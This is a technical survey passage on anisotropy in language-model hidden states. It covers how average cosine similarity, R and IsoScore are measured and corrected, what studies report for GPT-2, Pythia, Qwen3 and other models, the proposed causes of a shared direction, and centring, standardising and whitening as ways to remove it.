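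The norm of the average hidden state is a poor substitute for R if the vectors aren't first scaled to length 1. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested whether this norm correlates with the average cosine across the layers of many models. For several, including GPT-2 and the speech model HuBERT, they found no significant correlation. Raw norms usually grow with depth whether or not the directions become more alike, so this result isn't evidence against a shared direction.

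### Random directions and small samples

The comparison with the all-ones vector used 1/√d radians as the spread of angles between random directions. This value comes from the cosine between two random unit vectors u and v. Rotating the space doesn't change their inner product, so we can rotate v onto the first axis, which makes the cosine the first coordinate of u. The squares of u's d coordinates sum to 1 and have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 0.0156 for d = 4096 and 0.036 for d = 768.

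The cosine of a single random pair has a standard deviation of 0.0156. The average over 1,000 independent random pairs has a standard deviation of only 0.0156 / √1000 = 0.0005, so an average cosine of 0.02 over that many pairs is clearly different from chance, although a single pair at 0.02 wouldn't be. The effect would still be weak, with R at 0.14.

R needs a larger sample because it is biased upward. For n unit vectors, the previous section's formula for the norm of an average gives R² = c + (1 − c)/n, where c is the average cosine between different vectors. The second term arises because the squared norm of a sum includes each vector's inner product with itself. Even if c is 0, the expected R² is 1/n. For 32 uniformly random directions, R is therefore about 1/√32 = 0.18, although the true value is 0. With 1,000 directions, it falls to about 0.03.

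Solving the formula for c corrects the bias:

average cosine between different vectors = (nR² − 1) / (n − 1)

For the three two-dimensional vectors, (3 × 0.538 − 1) / 2 = 0.31, which matches the average of their three cosines. For the 32 random directions, the result is close to 0. It can be slightly negative, in which case there is no evidence of a shared direction. The correction matters most when R is small. With 32 vectors and a true R of 0.5, the uncorrected value is only 0.52.

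Machina and Mercer compute the average cosine faster with an equivalent formula that uses the sum of the unit vectors. Adding up n unit vectors takes one pass through the data, whereas comparing all pairs takes about n²/2 inner products. This let them compute average cosines on 425 million sentences.

A small sample also gives an unreliable mean direction. The expected cosine between the true mean direction and one estimated from n vectors is roughly R / √(R² + (1 − R²)/n). With 32 vectors, that is 0.96 (an error of 17 degrees) when R = 0.5, and 0.49 (about 60 degrees) when R = 0.1. Measuring cosines to the mean on the same vectors used to compute it also makes them too high. Using separate vectors for each step avoids this.

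### Which tokens enter the average

The identity between average cosine and R² assumes independent draws, and tokens from one text aren't independent. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The average cosine between last-token hidden states of different prompts stayed roughly constant across all layers but the last, which wasn't measured. It was around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 for a Pythia model. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), who found that cosine similarity rises with depth in Llama. They compared tokens of the same prompt, which attend to one another and so come to share content.

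When a sample comes from a few long texts, some of its token pairs come from the same text, which can inflate R. Suppose that tokens from different texts have an average cosine of 0 and tokens from the same text have an average of 0.4. In a pooled sample from ten texts of equal length, about one pair in ten comes from the same text, so the average cosine is 0.04 and R appears to be 0.2. Comparing only tokens from different texts removes this effect, but the correction for small samples doesn't, because it treats every token as an independent draw.

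Token frequency also changes the result. In the sixth layer of BERT-base, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that frequent tokens have shorter average vectors and a wider spread across contexts. The function word "once" has a mean squared norm of 494, of which the average vector accounts for 240, compared with 486 and 405 for "winked". If all the vectors are treated as equally long, the average cosine between two occurrences of the same word is about 0.49 for "once" and 0.83 for "winked". Sampling tokens in proportion to how often they occur gives mostly words like "once", while weighting every vocabulary item equally includes many more like "winked". Comparing R between frequent and rare tokens also requires the small-sample correction, since even ten random directions would give an R of about 0.32.

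The average cosine also depends on language. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, ran sentences in 30 languages through nine open models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured the average cosine of 1,000 random token pairs per layer. In the final layer of every model, languages with less training text tended to have higher averages. The rank correlation between the amount of available text and the average cosine (−1 would mean exactly opposite orderings) was −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B, −0.58 in Qwen3 8B and −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B. Amharic was an exception, which Meyer and Buys attribute to its script. A figure measured on English text may therefore be too low for a multilingual sample.

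In the Pythia models, Machina and Mercer found no significant differences between kinds of English text, such as emails, philosophy papers and Wikipedia.

### From GPT-2 to Qwen3

Ethayarajh took sentences from a set of public similarity tests, kept words that appeared in at least five different contexts, and sampled 1,000 word vectors per layer. In GPT-2 small, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. He concluded that this crowding of directions is inherent to how these models represent words in context, or at least a by-product of it.

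The Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same text, are a counterexample, at least in their last layer. Machina and Mercer ran sentences from the training data through five of them, using fewer sentences for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. That model had an average cosine of 0.14 between tokens and 0.50 between occurrences of the same token. The two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, were more like GPT-2, and their directions became much more tightly clustered in the last layer.

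The large Pythia models, which Machina and Mercer call isotropic (evenly spread in direction), are isotropic only by comparison with other models. An average cosine of 0.14 is nine times the standard deviation for a random pair at d = 4096, and it corresponds to an R of 0.37. The mean direction is clear but accounts for only 14 per cent of the squared length.

Their title seems to contradict that of Godey and colleagues, but the measurements are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about which layer matters. Godey and colleagues compared random pairs of hidden states from models of text, speech and images, and found raised average cosines in at least some layers of nearly all the models. The average was at least 0.2 in every layer of the speech models, but low in two of the image models. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model also has high averages in its middle layers, and they drop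 only at the end.

Godey and colleagues also provide a more demanding baseline than random directions. They took random input vectors, added the same random vector to each, and passed them through a single layer with untrained random weights. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs at every length they tried for the added vector. A small non-zero average cosine in a trained model is therefore not necessarily learned.

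The average cosine measured in GPT-2 depends on the method. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, Li, Livescu and colleagues (2025) compared the last tokens of 100 different 512-token passages. In GPT-2 small, the average cosine was 0.76 after the final layer's multilayer perceptron and 0.17 after the same layer's attention module. Ethayarajh's value of almost 1 may be higher because he used words from all positions in short sentences, or because he recorded the vectors after the final LayerNorm, whose bias adds the same vector to every hidden state.

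Few final-layer numbers exist for models from 2025 and 2026. Meyer and Buys plot average cosine similarities for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 and describe a dramatic drop in Gemma's last layer, but they tabulate only how much further training changed the averages. When they continued training Qwen3 8B on ten African languages with a penalty on high cosine similarity, the final-layer average fell by 0.69. Since R² can't be negative, the original average on those languages must have been at least about 0.69. The same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B.

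*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports averages over 5,000 random pairs for several newer models, including 0.99 for Qwen3 8B. But these averages come from the layer where different languages overlap most, which is usually well before the final layer.

| Model | Where | Vectors compared | Average cosine | Implied R |
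|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Ethayarajh) | layers 2–8 | words in different contexts | about 0.6 | about 0.77 |
| GPT-2 small (Ethayarajh) | last layer | words in different contexts | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| GPT-2 small (Li and colleagues) | last layer, after the perceptron | last tokens of passages | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 large (Li and colleagues) | last layer, after the perceptron | last tokens of passages | 0.32 | 0.57 |
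| Pythia 6.9B (Machina and Mercer) | after the final LayerNorm | all tokens | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 8B (Holmström and colleagues) | layer with most language overlap | tokens in ten languages | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 8B (Meyer and Buys) | last layer | tokens in ten African languages | at least 0.69 | at least 0.83 |

Middle-layer values can't be used in place of final-layer ones, because the change near the end of the network differs between models. Directions spread out in Pythia 6.9B and Gemma 3 but gather more tightly in GPT-2. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that similarity also rises towards the last layers in most of the small Llama models it covers.

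A model's input embeddings are the table that turns tokens into vectors before the first layer. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) reports that the input embeddings of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B are about 60 times more anisotropic than those of the next most anisotropic of the six models compared, but this implies nothing about its final hidden states.

### Clusters and flat clouds with the same R

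Very different arrangements can have the same R. If a quarter of all hidden states point along each of four perpendicular directions, one pair in four has a cosine of 1 and the others have 0, so the average is 0.25 and R is 0.5. If every hidden state has a component of 0.5 along one shared direction and is otherwise random, nearly every pair has a cosine close to 0.25, and R is again 0.5.

A histogram of pairwise cosines has peaks at 0 and 1 for the four clusters and a single peak at 0.25 for the single cloud. A histogram of cosines to the mean doesn't separate the two cases, because the mean direction of the four clusters is equally far from all of them, and every hidden state has a cosine of exactly 0.5 to it, as in the single cloud.

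A histogram of cosines to the mean direction can have one peak even when the directions form several clusters, if those clusters are at similar distances from the mean. This weakens one common argument for a single concentration of directions. Liang and Li, whose text averages the previous section described, plotted the cosine between each text's vector and the mean direction of its class, human-written or machine-written. The histograms had one peak in all three of their models, and Liang and Li took this as evidence that each class has one preferred direction.

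R can also be 0 when directions are far from evenly spread. This happens if half of them point one way and half the opposite way, or if they spread evenly over a 100-dimensional subspace of a 4096-dimensional space. In the second case, the average pairwise cosine is 0, but its standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1, more than six times the 0.016 expected for directions spread evenly over all 4096 dimensions. The standard deviation of the cosines is therefore worth reporting alongside their average.

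*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports cosines between the vectors that single layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream, not between the hidden states themselves. For vectors from neighbouring layers and different tokens, the average cosine was −0.004, about what random vectors would give, but the standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the value for random vectors in 4096 dimensions. Random directions in roughly 900 dimensions would have the same spread. The paper's own analysis found the vectors concentrated in about 500 to 800 of the 4096 dimensions.

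### The eigenvalue spectrum and IsoScore

To find out how many dimensions a set of vectors uses, researchers subtract the average vector and compute the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvalues give the variance along a set of perpendicular directions, called principal components. The vectors spread equally in every direction if all the eigenvalues are equal, and mostly along a few directions if a few eigenvalues make up most of the total.

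Models with the same average cosine can differ greatly in how many principal components they need to cover most of their variance. Holmström and colleagues compared OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, with Qwen3 8B. Both have d = 4096 and an average cosine of 0.99 at the layers they compared, but OPT needs 3,477 components to cover 98 per cent of the variance, while Qwen3 needs 2.

Despite the figure for Qwen3, the other 4,094 dimensions still hold information about language. Holmström and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise which of ten languages a hidden state came from. In the layers where two components covered nearly all the variance, the classifier performed at chance level on those components and reached 96 to 99 per cent accuracy on the remaining ones, where the variations were small.

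A few abnormally long vectors could also explain such a low count. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the first token of a text can have a much larger norm than the rest in Qwen models. If one vector in 100 is 30 times as long as the others and always points the same way, it produces about 90 per cent of the variance. It barely affects the average cosine, since cosine similarity ignores length and the token appears in only 2 per cent of pairs. Recomputing the spectrum from unit vectors and leaving out the first tokens would show whether this is the cause.

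IsoScore condenses the spectrum into one number between 0 and 1. William Rudman and colleagues proposed it in 2022, arguing that average cosine doesn't measure how evenly the variance spreads over the dimensions. Meyer and Buys give the formula as

IsoScore = ((d − δ²(d − √d))² − d) / (d(d − 1))

where δ, the isotropy defect, measures how far the eigenvalues are from all being equal. If they are equal, δ is 0 and the score is 1. If a single dimension holds all the variance, δ is 1 and the score is 0. Writing δ out in terms of the eigenvalues λᵢ simplifies the formula to

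IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1), with k = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here k is the same effective number of dimensions used in the analysis of norms. With d = 4096, an IsoScore of 0.02 means that the vectors vary in about 83 effective dimensions.

IsoScore depends only on variance around the average, so moving the whole cloud away from the origin leaves it unchanged, while the same move can raise R from 0 to nearly 1. In Meyer and Buys's experiments, training Llama 3.1 8B with the penalty on cosine similarity lowered its average cosine by 0.20 and its IsoScore by 0.003 (about 12 effective dimensions). Training it to raise the IsoScore instead increased that score by 0.027 (about 110 dimensions) and lowered the average cosine by 0.05.

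IsoScore is sensitive to abnormally long vectors and doesn't detect clusters that happen to be spread evenly over the dimensions. It is also too low in small samples. For data with equal variance in all d dimensions, n vectors give k of about d / (1 + d/n) instead of d. With d = 4096 and the 5,000 vectors that Meyer and Buys used per language, perfectly even data would score about 0.55 instead of 1. With the same sample size, the error is at most about 2 per cent for hidden states that vary in fewer than 100 dimensions.

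### Spread and prediction quality

Many studies treat crowded directions as a defect and call them "degeneration". The main evidence that spread goes with better predictions comes from Li and colleagues. They compared dispersion, the average cosine distance between final-layer vectors, with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

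One study ran 100,000 passages of 512 tokens through models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, grouped the passages by perplexity, and computed the average distance between the last-token vectors within each group. This distance was larger in groups with lower perplexity, for encyclopedia articles, news and medical papers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation between perplexity and distance was absent in the early layers and grew stronger with depth.

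This is mainly a correlation across texts within one model. The model's hidden states are more alike on passages it predicts poorly, which could happen even if crowding doesn't harm prediction. When a model is uncertain, it may predict a similar set of common next tokens in many contexts. Since the final hidden states have similar lengths, similar predictions mean similar directions. Passages that are hard to predict might also resemble each other in content.

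Li and colleagues also tried to increase dispersion directly by training GPT-2 small with an extra term that rewards distance between hidden states. After 1,000 steps on encyclopedia text, the term lowered perplexity from 111.3 to 108.2 at the highest learning rate and from 83.0 to 82.0 at the lowest. On a mixture of encyclopedia text and computer code, the term pushed apart only vectors from different sources, and it lowered perplexity on the encyclopedia text from 171.7 to 158.8. These are small models at an early stage of training, when perplexity is still very high.

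In larger finished models, the same kind of intervention has had much less effect. Qwen3 8B averaged 25.3 per cent on African-language tests after training with the penalty, which lowered its average cosine by 0.69, and 25.2 per cent after the same training without it. Gemma 3 12B averaged 36.4 per cent with the penalty and 36.3 per cent without it. Meyer and Buys found the largest average gain, 0.4 points, in Gemma 3 4B. They applied the penalty only to the last layer and saw almost no change in the other layers, so training may have removed most of the shared component without changing what the rest of the network computes.

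## Finding and removing the source of the shared direction

A shared direction can lie along a single coordinate of the hidden states or spread over all of them. In several older models, one to three of the 768 coordinates account for nearly all of the average cosine similarity. Researchers disagree about why these coordinates dominate. The proposed causes are the training loss, self-attention, the final normalisation step and the way gradients build up during training. None of the experiments behind these proposals isolates a single cause.

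### Splitting the average cosine by coordinate

A cosine similarity is a sum of d products, one per coordinate, so an average over many pairs also splits into d parts. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, computed each part. For two vectors u and v, coordinate i contributes

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity over random pairs of tokens. If one coordinate contributes far more than the rest, the shared direction lies mostly along its axis. They call such coordinates rogue dimensions, and many other papers call them outlier dimensions.

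If two hidden states are drawn independently, each coordinate's average contribution to their cosine is the square of its entry in the average unit vector. These contributions add up to R², the average cosine. Dividing them by R² gives the squared entries of the mean direction. If one coordinate accounts for 99.6 per cent of the average cosine, the mean direction lies within about 4 degrees of that coordinate's axis.

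Timkey and van Schijndel sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. They tested GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and XLNet (another language model from 2019), all with 12 layers and d = 768. They compared these with Word2Vec and GloVe, two older tables that give each word one vector regardless of context.

They then deleted the top coordinates and recomputed every cosine. The last two columns of the table give r², the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones explain. A value near 1 means the same pairs still look similar, and a value near 0 means the deleted coordinates determined which pairs looked similar.

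| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | r² without top coordinate | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.64 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
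| Word2Vec | – | 0.13 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GloVe | – | 0.10 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The transformers depend on a few coordinates, while the two word tables mostly don't. XLNet is the most extreme, with a top coordinate in its final layer that averages 180, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were fixed at 180, it would make up about 99 per cent of the vector's squared length.

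A coordinate with a large constant value raises every cosine by about the same amount, so the average goes up but the ranking of pairs hardly changes. A coordinate that varies widely around zero adds nothing to the average cosine but can still determine which pairs look similar. Splitting the average cosine by coordinate identifies the first kind but misses the second. The r² test can miss the second kind too, because it deletes the coordinates that the split ranks highest.

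A single coordinate can give hidden states a shared direction. For example, at d = 4096, each vector has norm √4096 = 64 after RMSNorm and before the gain. Suppose that one coordinate equals 32 in every hidden state, which is 32 times the root mean square, and that the other entries are random with mean zero. This coordinate is 32/64 = 0.5 on the unit sphere, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to every cosine. The other 4,095 coordinates contribute zero on average, so the average cosine is 0.25 and R is 0.5.

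Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of a few coordinates and not a property of the whole space. This conclusion depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the whole space doesn't change cosine similarity, but it can spread one large coordinate over thousands of small ones. Machina and Mercer point out that whether a model has outlier dimensions at all can depend on the basis. After such a rotation, the shared direction in the example would be just as strong, but no coordinate would stand out. The split therefore locates the direction relative to the model's own axes without explaining its origin. The axes still matter somewhat, because the gain multiplies each coordinate separately and so might favour directions aligned with them.

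### Outlier dimensions and next-token predictions

A coordinate can dominate the cosine but barely affect the output. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers, by zeroing its gain and bias in the normalisation step. They measured how much the model's predictions changed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, deleting the coordinates that dominate the cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on the cosine and its influence on the predictions was milder in BERT.

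A possible reason comes from the formula for the logits, in which coordinate i adds its value times the unembedding matrix entry Wₜᵢ to the logit of token t. If those entries are nearly equal for all tokens, the coordinate shifts every logit by nearly the same amount, which has almost no effect after the softmax. If the entries differ, a constant coordinate changes each token's logit by a fixed amount in every context, which could encode how common the token is. Comparing the entries in column i of W in an open model would distinguish these cases.

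The large values also vary with the token's position and identity. In all four models, outlier dimensions responded strongly to full stops, to the first position of the input, or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions. The corresponding averages for RoBERTa were above 0.99 and 0.56. The first tokens that distort the norms in a pooled sample can therefore also produce some of its apparent shared direction.

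### Token frequency and the training loss

Jun Gao and colleagues proposed the best-known explanation in 2019, based on how the training loss changes the unembedding matrix. Suppose the model has hidden state h and gives token t probability pₜ. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η adds η(1 − pₜ)h to the row of the correct next token and −ηpₜh to the row of every other token. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly every step pushes its row away from the current hidden state. If the hidden states already share a direction, these pushes add up, and the rows of rare tokens drift in the opposite direction.

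The loss also pulls each hidden state h towards the row of the correct token and away from the probability-weighted average of all rows. If the rows of many rare tokens point the same way, together they push every hidden state the other way, which strengthens the shared direction. Daniel Biś and colleagues (2021) called the push on the incorrect rows the "common enemy effect".

Gao and colleagues proved that the best direction for a rare token is one that has a negative inner product with every hidden state. Machina and Mercer restate the condition under which LayerNorm guarantees that such a direction exists. Let s be the output of LayerNorm before gain and bias, so that its entries sum to zero, and let z = g ⊙ s + b be the final hidden state. Dividing each coordinate by its gain and adding up gives

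z₁/g₁ + … + z_d/g_d = b₁/g₁ + … + b_d/g_d

The right-hand side is the same for every token. If it is nonzero, all final hidden states lie on one side of a plane through the origin, and the plane's normal vector pointing to the other side has a negative inner product with all of them.

The guarantee doesn't extend to standard RMSNorm, which has no bias and doesn't subtract the mean, so its entries before the gain don't have to sum to zero. Even with LayerNorm, the theorem doesn't guarantee a large average cosine, because a tiny bias is enough to meet its conditions.

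Machina and Mercer list further gaps in this explanation. A confident model has small errors, so its updates are small. If the hidden states in a batch point in many directions, their pushes on a rare token's row partly cancel. Most models train with the Adam optimiser, which scales each parameter's update by its past gradients, so the plain formula is only an approximation. The checkpoints they studied also don't show the steady drift that the explanation predicts. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, the unembedding matrix became more evenly spread for about the first third of training, then less so until it was almost completely anisotropic. They don't know what started the reversal, but the common-enemy effect may well have accelerated the collapse once the directions were crowded.

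Godey and colleagues tested whether the shared direction depends on rare tokens. They computed average cosines on encyclopedia text for models that build their vectors from characters or bytes, such as ByT5 and CANINE. All of the models had clearly raised averages in at least one layer, and the averages seemed even higher in models that both read and predict single characters or bytes than in models with word-based parts. This is good evidence that a long list of rare words isn't the only cause. Frequency could still contribute, because bytes are also unevenly distributed, and many of the 256 possible values hardly occur in English text.

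### Self-attention and untrained layers

Godey and colleagues propose that self-attention itself favours hidden states that point in similar directions. Attention compares a query vector, computed from the current token, with a key vector computed from each token it can attend to. The inner product of query and key is a score, and a softmax converts the scores into weights on the tokens. Sharp attention, which puts most of the weight on a few tokens, requires large differences between scores.

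Their experiment with an untrained layer, in which they added the same random vector to all the inputs, also showed that attention became sharper as this vector grew, though the effect was small when the vector was small. They then followed a BERT model through its training checkpoints. In most attention heads, the average query and the average key came to point in similar directions in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last layers. Over the same period, attention became sharper in every layer.

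The size of the inner product between the average query and the average key can't explain the sharpening by itself. Write the query of token i as q̄ + aᵢ and the key of token j as k̄ + eⱼ, where q̄ and k̄ are the averages. The score is then

q̄ · k̄ + aᵢ · k̄ + q̄ · eⱼ + aᵢ · eⱼ

The first two terms don't depend on j, so they cancel in the softmax over j, just as scores of 1 and 2 give the same weights as scores of 101 and 102. The term that can sharpen attention is q̄ · eⱼ, which grows with the average query. It is the same for every query, so it directs all tokens towards the same few keys, much as an attention sink does. A shared component could therefore help a model build attention sinks, but the training curves don't show that it arose for that purpose.

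Godey and colleagues say that they correlate factors without identifying causes, and that they haven't proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy. They followed training only in BERT. Their comparison with other architectures gives only weak evidence that self-attention plays a role. Four of the five convolution-based image networks they tested had evenly spread directions, but one of these four, CvT, uses self-attention. The fifth, ResNet-50, didn't have evenly spread directions even though it doesn't use self-attention. Convolutional networks also differ from transformers in data layout, training and normalisation.

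Evidence from a newer model points the other way on training. In *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the average cosine between tokens of the same passage at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, using checkpoints from initialisation to the finished model. The rank correlation between depth and average cosine was strongly positive at initialisation, fell during training and ended negative. In this model, the untrained architecture produced the crowding with depth, and training counteracted it.

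The rank correlation measures only whether the average cosine rises or falls with depth. A model whose average rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.02 scores 1, and a model whose average falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.90 scores −1, although the second model's directions are much closer together. Liu and colleagues chose this measure because the average cosine of the last few layers showed the same pattern less clearly.

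They also ran one of the few controlled experiments on the subject, training four GPT-2-like models on a billion tokens each and changing only the width of the multilayer perceptrons. The wider the perceptrons, the less the directions crowded together with depth. All four models had the same attention design, so self-attention can't be the only influence.

### The final normalisation and the Pythia models

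Pythia 6.9B, whose directions spread out again at the end of the network, is the main evidence for the view that the last steps can undo the crowding. Machina and Mercer examined the gain and bias of the final LayerNorm in this and other models. A larger bias relative to the gain pushes all hidden states more strongly in the same direction. The large Pythia models had the smallest biases of the models compared, in absolute size and relative to their gains. Their biases stayed small as their gains grew steadily, while in the 70-million-parameter model bias and gain grew together as the directions crowded.

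Machina and Mercer's data support the claim that a small bias in the final normalisation accompanies evenly spread directions. This is weaker than their conclusion that the large Pythia models optimise that normalisation for isotropy. They do not explain why this would happen in some models and not in others, and they make no claim about cause and effect. Setting the bias of a trained model to zero and measuring the average cosine again would show how much of the shared direction comes from the bias.

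RMSNorm has no bias, but its gain can still weaken or strengthen a shared direction that lies along one coordinate, so a single learned number can create or remove most of the measured anisotropy. In the d = 4096 example, the outlier has the value 32 and accounts for 1024 of the total squared length of 4096. A gain of 0.25 on that coordinate, with gains of 1 elsewhere, reduces it to 8. Its squared value is then 64 out of 3136, and the average cosine falls from 0.25 to 0.02. A gain of 2 raises the average cosine to 0.57.

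Machina and Mercer also suspect that having separate embedding and unembedding matrices helps explain the even spread of hidden states in the Pythia models. Many models use one matrix for both, so the drifting rows of rare tokens would also be their input vectors. But separate matrices don't guarantee an even spread. All the Pythia models have them, and the two smallest are still strongly anisotropic. GPT-NeoX-20B, which resembles Pythia in architecture, data and training, also has separate matrices and is clearly less evenly spread. Machina and Mercer call for an ablation study with pairs of models that differ only in whether the two matrices are separate.

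Godey and colleagues call anisotropy inherent to self-attention. If "inherent" means unavoidable, the final layer of the large Pythia models is a counterexample, as are two of the image models that Godey and colleagues tested. If it means a tendency of attention layers that later steps can reverse, the two largest Pythia models tested are consistent with the claim, because their average similarity is high in the middle layers. Pythia 410M is harder to reconcile with it, since its similarities are relatively low through most of the network. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the attention mechanism while holding the rest of the model fixed.

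### Directions that early training favours

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause in the gradients. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix and the error signal at its output is δ, the gradient of the matrix is the outer product of δ and x. Directions in which the inputs are large therefore receive large updates. The layer's output then depends more on those directions, which can further concentrate later gradients in them.

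Bernas and colleagues combine this with the assumption that the activations of similar tokens lie near a smooth curved surface. A step of size t along the surface departs from the flat tangent plane by an amount proportional to t². If t is 0.1, the departure is on the order of 0.01, so updates along the surface are about ten times larger than updates perpendicular to it. Frequent tokens should strengthen the effect, because their input embeddings stay close to their average position during training. The correlation between log frequency and distance from that position was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, and about −0.2 and 0.1 in the two EuroBERT models.

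To test the theory, they used principal component analysis to find the main directions of activations from the first 30 per cent of training in ten models. They then compared the gradient energy (squared size) per dimension in these directions with that in an equal number of perpendicular directions. The ratio was usually well above 1 and fell later in training, from 66 to 27 in the last layer of OLMo-1B and from 21 to 1.6 in the last layer of EuroBERT-610m.

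Much of this result follows from the formula for the gradient. If the inputs have a typical size of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and the errors are unrelated to the inputs, the gradient energy is 100 times larger along the first direction. Principal component analysis picks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so a high ratio is expected whether or not the activations lie on a curved surface. The significance test was also coarse, since it compared the main directions with 20 random sets and its smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/21, or 0.048.

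Bernas and colleagues subtract the average activation before they compute the gradients, which would remove any direction common to every token. Their experiment is therefore about variation around the average. They measure how unevenly the gradients spread, not how closely final hidden states gather around their mean direction. Their findings make it plausible that training concentrates variance in a few directions early on, but they don't directly explain why R is above zero.

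### Centring, standardising and whitening

Removing a shared direction from recorded hidden states doesn't require knowing its cause. The usual methods all begin with a reference sample of hidden states and differ in how much they remove.

Centring subtracts the average vector of the reference sample from every hidden state. In the d = 4096 example, the average is 32 in the outlier coordinate and about 0 elsewhere. After centring, the outlier coordinate is 0 for every token, the norm falls from 64 to 55.4, and the average cosine falls from 0.25 to 0.

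Centring does not remove the outlier's influence if its value varies between hidden states. Suppose it equals 60 in half the hidden states and 4 in the other half, with the remaining entries scaled so that every norm is still 64. Its average is again 32, and the average cosine is again 0.25. Centring turns the values into 28 and −28. Two tokens that both had 60 then have an expected cosine of 0.61, two that both had 4 have 0.16, and mixed pairs have −0.31. The average cosine falls to 0.04, but a single coordinate still determines which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring lowered the average cosine in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, but one to three coordinates still largely determined the differences between pairs.

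Standardising divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation in the reference sample. The varying outlier becomes 1 or −1, on the same scale as any other coordinate, and its influence on the cosine falls to about 0.001 or less. Standardising also cancels the gain, which multiplies a coordinate's deviation from its mean and its standard deviation by the same factor and so leaves the cosines unchanged. It works badly on coordinates that barely vary. The fixed outlier has a standard deviation of 0, so the division is impossible, and a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.001 would have its rounding errors multiplied by a thousand. Researchers can drop such coordinates or set a minimum for the divisor. Standardising also doesn't remove a dominant direction that runs diagonally across many coordinates.

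All-but-the-top, which Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath (2018) proposed for word vectors, handles diagonal directions. It centres the vectors, finds their principal components, and subtracts each vector's projection onto the top few. Mu and Viswanath suggest removing about d/100 components, or 7 for d = 768 and 41 for d = 4096. In the example with the varying outlier, the first component is the outlier's axis, and removing it leaves only noise. In real models the right number is uncertain, and a top component may carry meaning. In the layer of Qwen3 8B that Holmström and colleagues examined, two components hold 98 per cent of the variance, so 41 is far more than the number of dominant directions.

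Whitening centres the vectors and then rescales them along each principal component so that all the variances are equal. It does this by multiplying the centred vectors by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. This removes correlations between coordinates and differences in scale, but it magnifies the lowest-variance components most, and these may be mainly noise.

The effect on the example is easiest to compare in one place. The values are expected average cosines for a large sample.

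| Method | Outlier fixed at 32 | Outlier at 4 or 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Centring | 0 | 0.04, but from −0.31 to 0.61 by pair |
| Standardising | 0, if the constant coordinate is dropped | about 0 |
| Removing the top component | 0 | 0 |
| Comparing ranks | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The method in the last row needs no reference sample. It replaces the entries of each vector with their ranks, from 1 to d, and correlates the ranks. An outlier that always has the top rank then adds only about 3/d to the correlation. However, it still adds that amount to every pair, and ranking discards the sizes of all the other entries.

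The size and content of the reference sample matter more for more ambitious methods. For centring, the average of n independent unit vectors misses the true average by about √((1 − R²)/n), which is 0.027 for n = 1,000 and R = 0.5, small compared with R. Standardising estimates each standard deviation with a relative error of roughly 1/√(2n), or about 2 per cent for 1,000 vectors, if the values follow a bell curve. Whitening needs more than d vectors, because the covariance matrix of n vectors has at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues and needs d of them to have an inverse. With 8,192 vectors at d = 4096, even data whose true eigenvalues all equal 1 would give estimates between about 0.09 and 2.9, according to a standard result on random matrices. Narrowing that range to 0.8–1.2 takes about 400,000 vectors.

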